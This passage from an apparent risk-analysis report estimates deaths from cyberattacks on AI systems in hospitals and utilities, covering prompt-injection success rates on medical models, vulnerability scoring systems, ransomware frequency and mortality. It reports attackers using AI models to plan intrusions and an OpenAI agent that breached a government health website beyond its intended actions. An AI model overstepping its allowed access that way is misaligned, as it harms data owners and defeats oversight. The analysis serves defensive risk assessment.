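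A larger test from February 2026 produced a much lower rate. According to Science-Based Medicine, researchers from Mount Sinai and the Mayo Clinic gave 20 language models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical claims. Intelligibberish's *AI Models Accept Medical Misinformation 32% of the Time, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the models accepted false claims 32 percent of the time, and more often when the claims were written in professional clinical language. For example, several models endorsed a discharge note that advised a patient with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk.

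The 94 and 32 percent rates come from different kinds of attack, so the drop does not show that models became safer. The 2026 researchers inserted false information and checked whether the model accepted it, while Lee and colleagues inserted instructions designed to make the model comply. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* reports that in an earlier experiment with invented medical terms, a one-line warning in the prompt sharply reduced the models' errors. An attack success rate therefore depends on the model, the attack and the defences. These tests are also weak evidence about AI in a power grid, where a model that forecasts demand may read only numbers and have no instructions to override.

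### From an attack success rate to P

Testers choose an attack they expect to work, give themselves the access it needs, and usually leave out the defences of a real installation. Lee and colleagues, for instance, assumed that malicious code was already running in the patient's browser. P has to include the chance of getting that far:

P = access × delivery × effect

Access is the chance that an attacker can alter the model's input. Delivery is the chance that, given access, the manipulated input gets past filters and other defences. Effect is the chance that the model then does what the attacker wants. An attack success rate usually measures only effect.

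Suppose a hospital's chatbot is as easy to manipulate as the models in the main experiment, so effect is 0.944. If 5 percent of attackers gain access and 40 percent of their inputs get past the filters, P is about 0.019, one-fiftieth of the test result. If 20 percent gain access and the hospital has no filters, P is about 0.19. The access and delivery figures are invented, but a real estimate could easily have a tenfold range too, because laboratory tests rarely measure either.

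Test results as high as 94 percent are still useful because they imply that the model will stop almost no attacks by itself, so P depends nearly entirely on access and delivery. Measuring effect more precisely would then be a poor use of time. Lowering effect from 94 to 80 percent would reduce P by only about 15 percent, while halving access would halve P. A low test result would be less informative because an attacker may know a better attack than the testers did.

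Estimates for delivery and effect must describe the attackers who reach those stages. People who can break into a hospital's network are probably also better than average at evading filters, so a filter's success rate against random attackers would overstate the protection. Filters also tend to perform well against attacks their designers knew about, so a realistic test lets attackers see the filter's responses and adapt to them.

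Real attackers can also try more than once. If a single message works 5 percent of the time and an attacker sends 20, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. Either figure can serve as P, as long as A (the number of attempts per year) counts messages when P is 5 percent and attackers when P is 64 percent. Combining the number of attackers with the 5 percent figure would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 13.

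A success rate per answer or per alarm is also different from the chance that a whole attack works. In the alarm tests by Ugwuabonyi and Perkins, falsifying one signal suppressed 38 percent of genuine heart-rate alarms. An attacker who did this throughout a hospital would almost certainly suppress some alarms but not all of them. It's therefore better to leave effect close to 1 and count only the people whose alarms fail as exposed. Modeling the result as a 38 percent chance of suppressing every alarm might give the same expected deaths, but it would make the chance of a very large death toll far too high.

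Lee and colleagues list the absence of clinicians as a limitation of their study. In the equation, a doctor who rejects bad advice lowers Q, the chance that the effect reaches people, so an analyst who also lowers P to account for that doctor counts the same safeguard twice.

### How CVSS calculates a score

The most widely used vulnerability score is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains. An analyst rates a vulnerability on eight metrics, converts the ratings to numbers and puts them into a formula. For a vulnerability whose effects stay within the system that contains it, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives the base score as follows (NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database):

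Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Base score = impact + exploitability, with a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place

The impact part of the score measures how much an attack damages confidentiality (secrecy), integrity (correctness) and availability (access). Each gets 0 for no loss, 0.22 for some loss and 0.56 for total loss. If all three are 0, the whole score is 0.

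Suppose an attacker can manipulate a model's input so that its output is completely unreliable, without stealing data or shutting anything down. The impact is 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.60. The table shows the score under the easiest and hardest conditions for the attacker.

| Metric | Easiest conditions | Hardest conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Over the internet: 0.85 | Physical presence: 0.20 |
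| Attack complexity | Low: 0.77 | High: 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None: 0.85 | Administrator: 0.27 |
| User interaction | None: 0.85 | Required: 0.62 |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 0.12 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Base score | 7.5 | 3.8 |

Exploitability differs by a factor of 32 between the columns, but the score only doubles because CVSS adds impact and exploitability. Expected deaths are probability multiplied by harm, so a practically impossible attack would contribute almost nothing to them, but it would still score more than 3 points if its impact were this large. A vulnerability that scores 8 could therefore have twice the expected harm of one that scores 4, 50 times as much, or less, depending on where the two vulnerabilities are.

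The CVSS score also leaves out most of what determines how many people die. It is the same whether a model runs in one hospital or 600, and the same for a spam filter if an attacker can make its output equally unreliable. CVSS assigns 0.56 to both total loss of availability and total loss of integrity, so switching off the warning model would also score 7.5 under the easiest conditions. In the nursing example from the previous section, Q was 0.58 for false scores. If staff always notice a shutdown and the fallback still works 80 percent of the time, Q is 0.2 for a shutdown. All else equal, silently falsifying the model's scores would kill nearly three times as many people as shutting it down, although both attacks have the same CVSS score.

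The numbers in the formula come from fitting it to experts' opinions. *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022) describes how members of the CVSS group sorted real vulnerabilities into five levels of severity. Mathematicians then devised an equation that put most of them in about the right range. Critics, including Jonathan Spring, a co-author of the 2022 study, object that nobody has justified particular values, such as 0.62 for an attack from a neighbouring network.

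To test the formula, Mell and colleagues had 12 experts from the CVSS group compare pairs drawn from 66 types of vulnerability, which make up 90 percent of the entries in the national database. The official scores differed by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest set of scores that fitted the experts' combined judgments. The formula therefore closely reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it, but the study did not test whether those opinions predict harm.

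CVSS 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, has a separate safety metric with two substantive values, "present" and "negligible". CERT/CC's *Safety* defines them using the categories of an international standard for safety-related control systems. "Present" covers everything from the standard's "marginal" consequences to its "catastrophic" ones, so a serious injury to one person gets the same value as a hundred deaths. The metric does not affect the final score, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*. NVD doesn't include it in its entries. A hospital can change the score by entering its own judgment about safety in another part of CVSS 4.0, but someone there has to know what the vulnerable system does for patients.

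### EPSS and SSVC

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, uses machine learning to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a known software vulnerability within the next 30 days. The estimate changes daily with evidence such as the vulnerability's age, online discussion of it and the availability of attack code. If a score stayed at 5 percent all year, the chance of exploitation within the year would be 1 − 0.95^(365/30), or about 46 percent.

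That 46 percent would be the chance of exploitation somewhere in the world. The chance for one hospital could be much lower, and EPSS does not account for the hospital's own defences. The EPSS score also combines how often attackers try with how often they succeed, so multiplying it by A would count the attempts twice. EPSS covers only vulnerabilities in the public catalogue, which will not include problems such as poisoned data in a hospital's own model.

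Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, examined EPSS scores for 1,226 vulnerabilities that CISA lists as known to have been exploited. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9 percent had ever had a score of 0.5 or more, and 22.4 percent had no score at all. The researchers conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor. The missing scores are a weakness, but the low scores are weak evidence against EPSS. If 100,000 vulnerabilities each have a 1 percent chance of exploitation and EPSS correctly gives each a score of 0.01, attackers will still exploit about 1,000 of them. A fairer test would take all the vulnerabilities with a score of 0.05, including those that nobody exploited, and check whether attackers exploited about 5 percent of them.

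Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives a recommendation instead of a number. In CISA's version, analysts consider whether attackers already exploit the vulnerability, how much control it gives them, whether they can automate the attack, and how it would affect the organisation's mission and public well-being. They then assign one of four labels, from "track" (fix it on the normal schedule) to "act" (fix it as soon as possible). SSVC is more relevant to deaths than the CVSS base score because it rates effects on well-being as minimal, material or irreversible, although "irreversible" doesn't distinguish one death from a thousand.

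An SSVC label can depend entirely on the judgment about mission and well-being. Koscinski and colleagues applied SSVC to 13 Microsoft vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. All 13 got the most urgent label when the combined impact on mission and well-being was set to high, and none did when it was set to low. A hospital therefore needs to check what another organisation assumed about the consequences before copying its SSVC label.

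### How the scores handle attacks on AI

Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, rated 56 published attacks on language models with four scoring systems. These were CVSS, SSVC, DREAD, which averages five ratings, and the Risk Rating from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. Many of the ratings barely varied between attacks. For example, 55 of the 56 attacks got the same CVSS rating for attack vector, and seven of the eight prompt injections got SSVC's most urgent label. The researchers conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models, and suggest that new ones could include attack success rates.

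Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers averaged and reviewed ratings from three language models, and averaging tends to make scores more similar. They also took the attacks from research papers, so nearly all the attacks had been publicly demonstrated. Similar scores are a fault only if the attacks differ in how dangerous they are, and the study has no independent measure of that.

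The differences between scoring systems are more informative. One of the attacks, which poisons language models for clinical use, scored "medium" on CVSS, "high" on DREAD, "critical" on OWASP's Risk Rating and "very high" on SSVC. An analyst who turned such labels into probabilities could get very different values of P for the same attack, depending on the system.

Ordinary software has the same problem. Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index on 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. Only five vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. When the researchers sorted the scores into levels, any two systems agreed about as often as they would by chance. This comparison somewhat understates their agreement, because EPSS scores most vulnerabilities close to zero and CVSS scores most of them high. The rankings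 from some pairs of systems, including CVSS and EPSS, had a weak to moderate correlation.

CVSS gave a score of 7 or more to 12 of the 13 vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited, but also to more than half of all 600 vulnerabilities. A high score is therefore weak evidence that attackers will exploit a vulnerability.

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, one of the newer proposals specific to AI, starts from a CVSS score and adds ratings for features of AI agents, such as how independently they act. Those features matter for Q because people have less chance to intervene when an agent acts alone. But the resulting score is still not a probability or a number of deaths.

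*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Its score multiplies likelihood by impact, gives extra weight to severe outcomes, and adjusts for factors such as where the system is used. It also uses Monte Carlo simulation, which draws uncertain inputs at random many times to show the spread of results. This is closer to the equation than CVSS is. However, a list of incidents leaves out systems that had none, so it can't by itself show how likely an incident is. The extra weight for severe outcomes may help set priorities, but it means the score is not an expected harm.

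### What the scores are good for

People who use these scores could fairly reply that nobody designed them to count deaths. Security teams have far more vulnerabilities than they can repair at once, and they need only a ranking to decide which to repair first. The national database gained 29,004 entries in 2024. Mell and colleagues accept that the arithmetic in CVSS is invalid for most purposes, but defend it as acceptable for ranking vulnerabilities by severity.

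FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes the base score as a measure of severity, not risk, so dividing it by 10 doesn't give a probability. *Understanding CVSS v3.1* recommends also considering factors outside CVSS, such as exposure and threat. A hospital that repairs vulnerabilities strictly in order of their base scores may leave the most dangerous one until last, because the scores don't account for harm to patients.

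The individual ratings are more useful than the total for estimating P. If CVSS rates a vulnerability as exploitable over the internet without an account, the estimate for access should be much higher than for one that requires an administrator's password. SSVC records whether attackers already exploit a vulnerability, and evidence that they do is a reason to raise both A and P. A hospital could test delivery and effect on a copy of its own system with the usual filters switched on, and use a wide range for access until it has its own evidence.

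## How often should attacks be expected?

A, the number of attack attempts per year, is difficult to measure because organisations rarely report failed attempts. Most published figures count successful attacks, and most of those involve ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. The attackers usually wanted money and ignored AI. The figures are still the best starting point because they show how often attackers break into hospital computers for any reason.

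### Ransomware in hospitals

In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay combined breach reports to the US government with a security company's data and found 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 74 affected 163 hospitals, roughly 4 percent of all US hospitals, or about 0.7 percent of hospitals per year.

That average is probably too low for hospitals that use AI. The attacked hospitals treated more patients than others and were less likely to be rural, and large hospitals are more likely to use predictive AI. Each attack hit an average of 2.2 hospitals. An analyst estimating the chance of a very large death toll should therefore assume about 12 attacks a year that can each hit several hospitals. Assuming 27 separate attacks on single hospitals would underestimate that chance.

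More recent counts come from Comparitech, a technology research site that tracks both attacks claimed by ransomware gangs and attacks confirmed by victims. The table combines Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2025) with later figures from *Healthcare ransomware attacks up 14%* (Diaz, 2026).

| Period | Area | Attacks on hospitals, clinics and other care providers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2021 | US | 374 (about 31 per half-year) | McGlave and colleagues |
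| First half of 2025 | US | 139 | Comparitech |
| First half of 2025 | World | 211 | Comparitech |
| Second half of 2025 | World | About 240 | Diaz |
| First half of 2026 | World | 247 | Diaz |

The rise from 31 to 139 probably overstates the growth, because the 2025 figure includes claims that may be false. Victims had confirmed only 44 attacks for that half-year. But confirmed counts are too low for recent months, since US health care companies take an average of 3.7 months after a ransomware attack to report the breach. By January 2026, the confirmed total for 2025 had reached 155, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

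An unconfirmed attack can still be serious. *Ransomware group claims attack on Missouri's Cedar County Memorial Hospital* (DysruptionHub, 2026) describes an outage that disrupted patient records, scan transfers and the routing of emergency patients. A ransomware group claimed responsibility, but the hospital had not confirmed that ransomware was involved.

Counts of ransomware attacks on health care in the same month can differ by a factor of almost ten. For February 2026, Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) lists 5 confirmed attacks on health care companies and 43 unconfirmed ones. *The State Of Ransomware February 2026* (2026), from the security vendor BlackFog, lists 82 publicly disclosed incidents across all sectors, 31 percent of them in health care, or about 25. BlackFog also included an attack from the previous year that the victim had only recently reported.

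These figures allow a rough update of the 0.7 percent. In the older data, there were 0.44 attacked hospitals for every attack on a care provider. If that ratio still holds, 139 attacks in half a year imply about 120 attacked US hospitals a year, or 3 percent. Using only the 44 confirmed attacks, and assuming they were all in the US, gives just under 1 percent. A range of 1 to 3 percent per hospital per year seems reasonable, though it would be too high if small clinics now make up a larger share of the attacks.

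An incident rate already includes the attackers' chance of getting in, so it should replace both A and most of the access term in P. The remaining part is the chance that an intruder then affects the AI. Ransomware that locks a hospital's computers may shut down its warning model even if the attackers don't know the model exists. Silent manipulation is probably much rarer, because a gang that wants a ransom needs the victim to notice. If 600 hospitals had an annual incident rate of 2 percent, there would be 12 incidents a year. If one intruder in 200 tampered with the warning model, there would be 0.06 cases of tampering a year. The one in 200 is an invented figure, and nobody has data to replace it.

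### Why past frequency can mislead

A transformer is no more likely to fail when its owner lacks a spare, but attackers choose their targets and look for weaknesses. McGlave and colleagues cite documents showing that large ransomware gangs deliberately targeted health care during the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals were under strain.

Attackers also react to defences. The British business secretary Liz Kendall wrote in an open letter that "Attackers go where defences are weakest", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. Suppose a gang attacks 10 of 100 hospitals a year. If half the hospitals install a defence that the gang can't beat, and the gang attacks 10 of the others instead, the annual chance of attack at each unprotected hospital rises from 10 to 20 percent. The national total is still 10 attacks a year, even though the protected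 hospitals no longer face any risk from the gang.

There is some evidence of such a shift. According to Comparitech's *Healthcare ransomware roundup* (2025), attacks on care providers fell in each of the first three quarters of 2025, while attacks on other health care businesses, such as billing companies, rose in the third. Comparitech suggests that earlier attacks may have prompted providers to improve their security. In the first half of 2026, attacks on these other businesses rose by nearly 35 percent and attacks on providers by 3 percent. However, the same pattern would appear if gangs had found billing companies more profitable.

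Money affects the rate of attacks in ways that are hard to predict. SiliconANGLE reports that the average ransom demand to care providers fell from $3.9 million in 2024 to $615,000 in 2025. Lower demands could make hospitals less attractive targets, or they could mean gangs now attack many small victims instead of a few large ones.

War can change the rate of attacks within weeks. Suppose a country's water utilities face 0.1 serious attacks a year in calm periods and two a year during a conflict, and that each year has a 20 percent chance of conflict. The long-run average is 0.48 attacks a year, but an analyst who has seen only calm years would estimate about 0.1. Even the correct average can hide the risk of several attacks in one year, because attacks cluster in conflict years. An analyst who assumed that attacks came independently at a constant 0.48 a year would put the chance of three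 or more in one year at 1.3 percent, when it is 6.5 percent.

### Attacks on infrastructure in 2026

The US and Israel began strikes on Iran in late February 2026. Soon afterwards, US intelligence agencies privately warned American companies about possible Iranian cyberattacks, according to Ronald and Bairin (2026), in *France blames Iran for 'unprecedented' supermarket fridge cyberattack*. In April, CISA, the FBI and other agencies issued a public advisory that Iran-affiliated hackers were exploiting programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the industrial computers that operate pumps and valves. Edwards (2026), in *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs*, reports that the agencies expanded the advisory in July to cover more manufacturers.

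A few days later, on July 26 and 27, a coordinated attack hit more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota and took one treatment plant offline for a few hours (Mondaq, *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure*, 2026). CISA said it had seen hackers target more than 100 exposed water systems that month (TechRadar, *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*, 2026). Some utilities told customers to boil their water, and some had to run their plants manually for long periods. The FBI reported flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. Minnesota officials said the attacks there had not affected the safety of drinking water (MeriTalk, *CISA Urges Water Utilities to Disconnect Exposed Systems*).

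The official notices about the July attacks did not name Iran, as SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns* points out, although two groups linked to Iran later claimed the Minnesota attack. The methods the agencies described don't require AI. Attackers found controllers reachable from the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out.

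In October, hackers turned up the temperature in refrigeration systems at about 700 shops and food businesses in France. The French government blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard and said the same hackers had targeted small hydroelectric plants, with moderate effects (MTPR, *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks*, 2026). The attacks caused at least 15 fires. A second wave in November affected businesses in at least 11 European countries and some sites of the French national blood service (Computer Crime Research Center, *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC*, 2026). Blood service staff quickly noticed and corrected the rising temperatures. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used a Chinese AI model against the French supermarkets, but he offered no evidence (Freedom Bunker, *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate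 Systems*, 2026).

The evidence of AI use is much better for an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, between December 2025 and February 2026. The security company Dragos examined 350 files and other traces of the attack, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* (2026) reports that the attackers used Anthropic's Claude to plan and carry out the intrusion, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse data. They broke into the utility's office network but failed to reach its operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. They seemed to have no experience with this technology, but the AI helped them identify it and look for a way in.

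That matters because a shortage of engineering knowledge has helped keep physical sabotage rare. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes malware aimed at Israeli water plants. Its code for spreading over USB drives worked, but the code meant to raise the chlorine level only added text to a file. If AI can supply the missing knowledge, the low frequency of past sabotage is a poor guide to the future.

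US agencies have also issued advisories about attackers' use of AI. *Hackers Using AI to Target Siemens PLCs in Critical US Sectors* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a joint August advisory from CISA, the National Security Agency and others. In November, the FBI warned about ARTEX, a program that uses AI models to break into networks with little human help. Attackers had used it since at least August against organisations in sectors including energy and health care. The FBI did not name any hospital that attackers had breached with it, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026).

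No attacker in these cases is known to have manipulated an AI system that a utility or hospital relied on. A database attack documented by the security company Sysdig came a little closer. An AI agent ran the whole attack and got in through an unpatched server for building AI applications, but it used that server only to reach the database (Shivam, *First AI-run ransomware attack highlights emerging cyber threat landscape*). The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that people want to sabotage critical services, but weak evidence about how often they would do it through a service's own AI.

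### What AI has changed

AI has made some kinds of attack far cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research systems in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

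In spring 2026, AI had no such cost advantage. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview cost about $2,900 to $3,500 per success on an easier AISI network, compared with $1,750 to $2,625 for a human expert. Bowley assumed the expert would need 14 hours, but AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the time at roughly 20 hours, which would raise the human cost to between $2,500 and $3,800. These estimates are rough, but AI's cost per success still seems to have fallen by more than 90 percent within the year, and on a harder network.

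Real attacks would cost more than $168, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The safeguards may matter least, because the FBI found that attackers using ARTEX mostly choose Chinese models with no observable guardrails for this kind of work. In the security company Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges but none in the most difficult category (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). In an AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview compromised a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts (*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*).

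Lower costs can raise A by making more targets worth attacking. Suppose one attempt in a thousand ends in a ransom payment of $615,000, so an attempt brings in $615 on average. A gang would lose money if each attempt took $2,500 of an expert's time, but it would make a profit if each attempt cost $168. This applies less to a government that wants to cause damage, because it may never have been short of money for attacks.

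Reports on ARTEX include the number of failed attempts, which is rare. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), a Chinese espionage group used the tool against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, or about 4 percent. Another group tried to enter more than 2,250 customer accounts after breaching a backup provider, and investigators found at least 162 compromised, or about 7 percent. Both percentages could be too low, since investigators may not have found every victim.

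Estimating A from the number of attackers would miss intrusions that nobody ordered. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health statistics website and read non-public files. OpenAI did not detect the breach until August and said that the agent "took actions we did not intend", according to The Irish Times' *Could the Australian health service website hack happen in Ireland?* (2026).

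Attacks on care providers rose by 3 percent in the first half of 2026, which suggests that AI had not yet caused a large increase in attacks on hospitals, although that period predates ARTEX and the Astra models. According to techUK's *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack. The NCSC expects AI mainly to make existing kinds of attack faster and more numerous. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC also advises organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. For now, it would be sensible to multiply the hospital rate by an uplift factor with a wide range, perhaps from 1 to 5, and to revise the factor when counts for late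 2026 appear. Experts' estimates may help to narrow the range.

### Estimating the rate of something that has never happened

As of December 2026, there appears to be no documented case of someone dying because an attacker exploited an AI model in critical infrastructure. The closest case was a 2024 attack using ordinary ransomware on Synnovis, a company that tests blood for London hospitals. The attack contributed to a patient's death, and British police are considering a homicide investigation, according to Infostart's *Először felelhet egy hacker emberölés miatt* (2026), a Hungarian report based on the BBC's coverage.

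A record with no events still limits how high the rate can plausibly be. Suppose 400 hospitals have each run a warning model for two and a half years, which makes 1,000 system-years, and nobody has died from an attack on one. If fatal attacks come independently at a constant rate of λ per system-year, the chance of seeing none in n system-years is e^(−λn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

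e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.003 per system-year, or 1.2 fatal attacks a year across all 400 hospitals. The bound applies to attacks that succeeded, reached patients and killed someone, so multiplying it by P and Q would count those steps twice.

Calculating expected deaths also requires an average rate, not a bound. One way to get an average is to treat all rates as equally plausible before looking at the record. After 1,000 system-years without an event, the average is then 1 fatal attack per 1,000 system-years, or 0.4 a year across the 400 hospitals. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative starting assumption, gives 0.2 a year. The record is too short to show which assumption is better.

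The rule assumes that the systems are independent. If all 400 hospitals run the same model and one attack would hit them all, the record is equivalent to observing one system for two and a half years. The bound is still 1.2 attacks a year, but each could affect all 400 hospitals, so the bound on hospitals affected rises from 1.2 to 480 a year.

It is equally doubtful that the attack rate is constant, because attackers' tools and motives changed so much in 2026. If only the last three months resemble the future, the useful record shrinks to 100 system-years and the bound rises to 12 fatal attacks a year.

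Finally, the bound holds only if someone would have recognised a fatal attack. A death after a suppressed alert can look like any other death on the ward. If investigators recognise only one such attack in ten, the bound again rises tenfold, to 12 a year.

Even if all three assumptions hold, waiting for more data is a slow way to demonstrate safety. The 400 hospitals would have to run for 300 years without a fatal attack to bring the bound down to one per century for all of them combined.

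## How many people die when a critical service fails?

Once an attack gets past every check and fallback, the number of deaths depends on how many people are exposed (N), their baseline risk of death (b) and the relative increase in that risk (r). Nobody has measured r for an attack on an AI system. The closest evidence comes from hospitals that lost their computers to ransomware and from places that lost electricity or safe drinking water.

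### Patients in hospital when ransomware struck

McGlave and colleagues, whose count of ransomware attacks gave the estimate that 0.7 percent of US hospitals are attacked per year, also measured how the attacks affected patients. They linked their list of attacks from 2016 to 2021 to bills sent to Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. They released the first version of their paper in 2023, and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy* published a revised version in 2026.

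In the published version, hospitals treated 17 to 24 percent fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026). The in-hospital death rate rose by 34 to 38 percent among patients already admitted when the attack began.

Simply comparing death rates before and during an attack would overstate that second figure, because patients still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home, and more of them would die anyway. Hannah Neprash, one of the researchers, explained their solution to the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) with two imaginary patients who are admitted at the same time. José leaves before the attack, while Gabriel is still in hospital when it starts. The researchers calculated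 the gap in death rates between such patients at attacked hospitals, then subtracted the corresponding gap at hospitals that were not under attack. If 3 percent of the Josés and 7.5 percent of the Gabriels die at attacked hospitals, compared with 3 and 6 percent elsewhere, the gaps are 4.5 and 3 percentage points, so the attack accounts for 1.5 points.

The researchers did this with two sets of comparison hospitals. The ranges in the table follow from the standard errors in McGlave and colleagues' appendix.

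| Comparison hospitals | Extra deaths per 100 patients | 95% range | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state | 1.27 | 0.4 to 2.1 | 34% |
| Hospitals that suffered an attack at least five weeks later | 1.40 | 0.5 to 2.3 | 38% |

The second comparison is with hospitals that were attacked later, because attacked hospitals may be unusual. In 2019 they had a death rate of 3.1 percent, against 2.7 percent at the matched hospitals. Hospitals attacked earlier and later are probably more alike, provided that the timing of attacks is close to random. The researchers tested this with ten characteristics of each hospital in the week before its attack, including admissions, revenue and death rates, and none predicted when the attack came.

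Based on the 95 percent ranges of the two estimates, the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 60 percent. The figure "34 to 38 percent", which people often quote as the range of uncertainty, only spans the two estimates themselves.

The restriction to patients already in hospital matters because an attack changes which patients a hospital admits. In the 2023 version, ambulance arrivals fell by 26 percent in the first week, and heart attacks, strokes and sepsis fell from 14.8 to about 13.1 percent of admissions. If the sickest people go elsewhere, the death rate among new patients can fall even while their care gets worse. The 2023 version's estimate for people admitted during the first week, a 13 to 15 percent increase in the death rate, may therefore be too low. The change in admissions doesn't distort the estimate for patients who arrived before anyone knew about the attack.

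In the 2023 version, deaths in hospital rose, but deaths within 30 days did not rise significantly. Both should rise if the attacks killed people who would otherwise have lived for months. Perhaps staff could not arrange to move some dying patients out of hospital, so the attacks changed only where those patients died. But the 95 percent range for the change in 30-day deaths was about −0.8 to 1.2 per 100 patients, which includes both zero and 0.8, the rise in hospital deaths. The data are therefore consistent with the attacks having caused none of the extra hospital deaths or all of them.

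The increase was larger in more severe attacks. For the 31 attacks in which news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, the 2023 version found an increase of 36 to 55 percent, compared with 21 to 36 percent for all attacks. For Black patients, it was 62 to 73 percent. An analyst should use a value of r well below the average for an attack that only slows a hospital down, and probably one above the average for a complete shutdown.

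### From a percentage to a number of deaths

An r of 0.34 is probably too high for the exposed patients. The researchers calculated it by dividing 1.27 points by 3.7 percent, the average death rate of all the patients in the comparison, but the exposed patients were sicker than the others. At the comparison hospitals, the death rate of patients like Gabriel was about 2.8 points higher than that of patients like José before any adjustment for age and illness. The exposed patients' baseline was therefore probably a little over 6 percent, and an extra 1.27 points is an increase of about 20 percent.

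Either pair of numbers works, because a b of 3.7 percent with an r of 0.34 gives the same 1.27 points as a b of 6.3 percent with an r of 0.2. Mixing numbers from different groups can give misleading results. The high-risk patients in the New Jersey study of warning models had a death rate of 18.6 percent. Applying an r of 0.34 to them gives 6.3 extra deaths per 100 patients, which is five times the overall estimate of 1.27 and almost three times the 2.27 that the 2023 version found for Black patients. Sicker patients may well suffer more from an outage, and the published study, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), did find larger effects in intensive care, but an effect five times the overall estimate would be a guess.

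Two death tolls from this research are in circulation. The security vendor Paubox traces the older one, 42 to 67 Medicare patients over six years, to an early version of the analysis. Straw and colleagues give 69 to 76 for the published version. Dividing each toll by the matching increase in risk shows where the difference comes from:

| Version | Deaths | Extra deaths per 100 patients | Implied number of exposed patients |
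|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, lower estimate | 42 | 0.77 | 5,450 |
| 2023, higher estimate | 67 | 1.23 | 5,450 |
| 2026, lower estimate | 69 | 1.27 | 5,430 |
| 2026, higher estimate | 76 | 1.40 | 5,430 |

The estimated death toll rose because the estimated risk to each patient rose, while the number of exposed patients hardly changed. The newer estimate of 69 to 76 deaths, or about one per attack, should therefore replace the older one. The uncertainty is much wider than 69 to 76, since the 95 percent range for the lower 2026 estimate corresponds to about 22 to 116 deaths.

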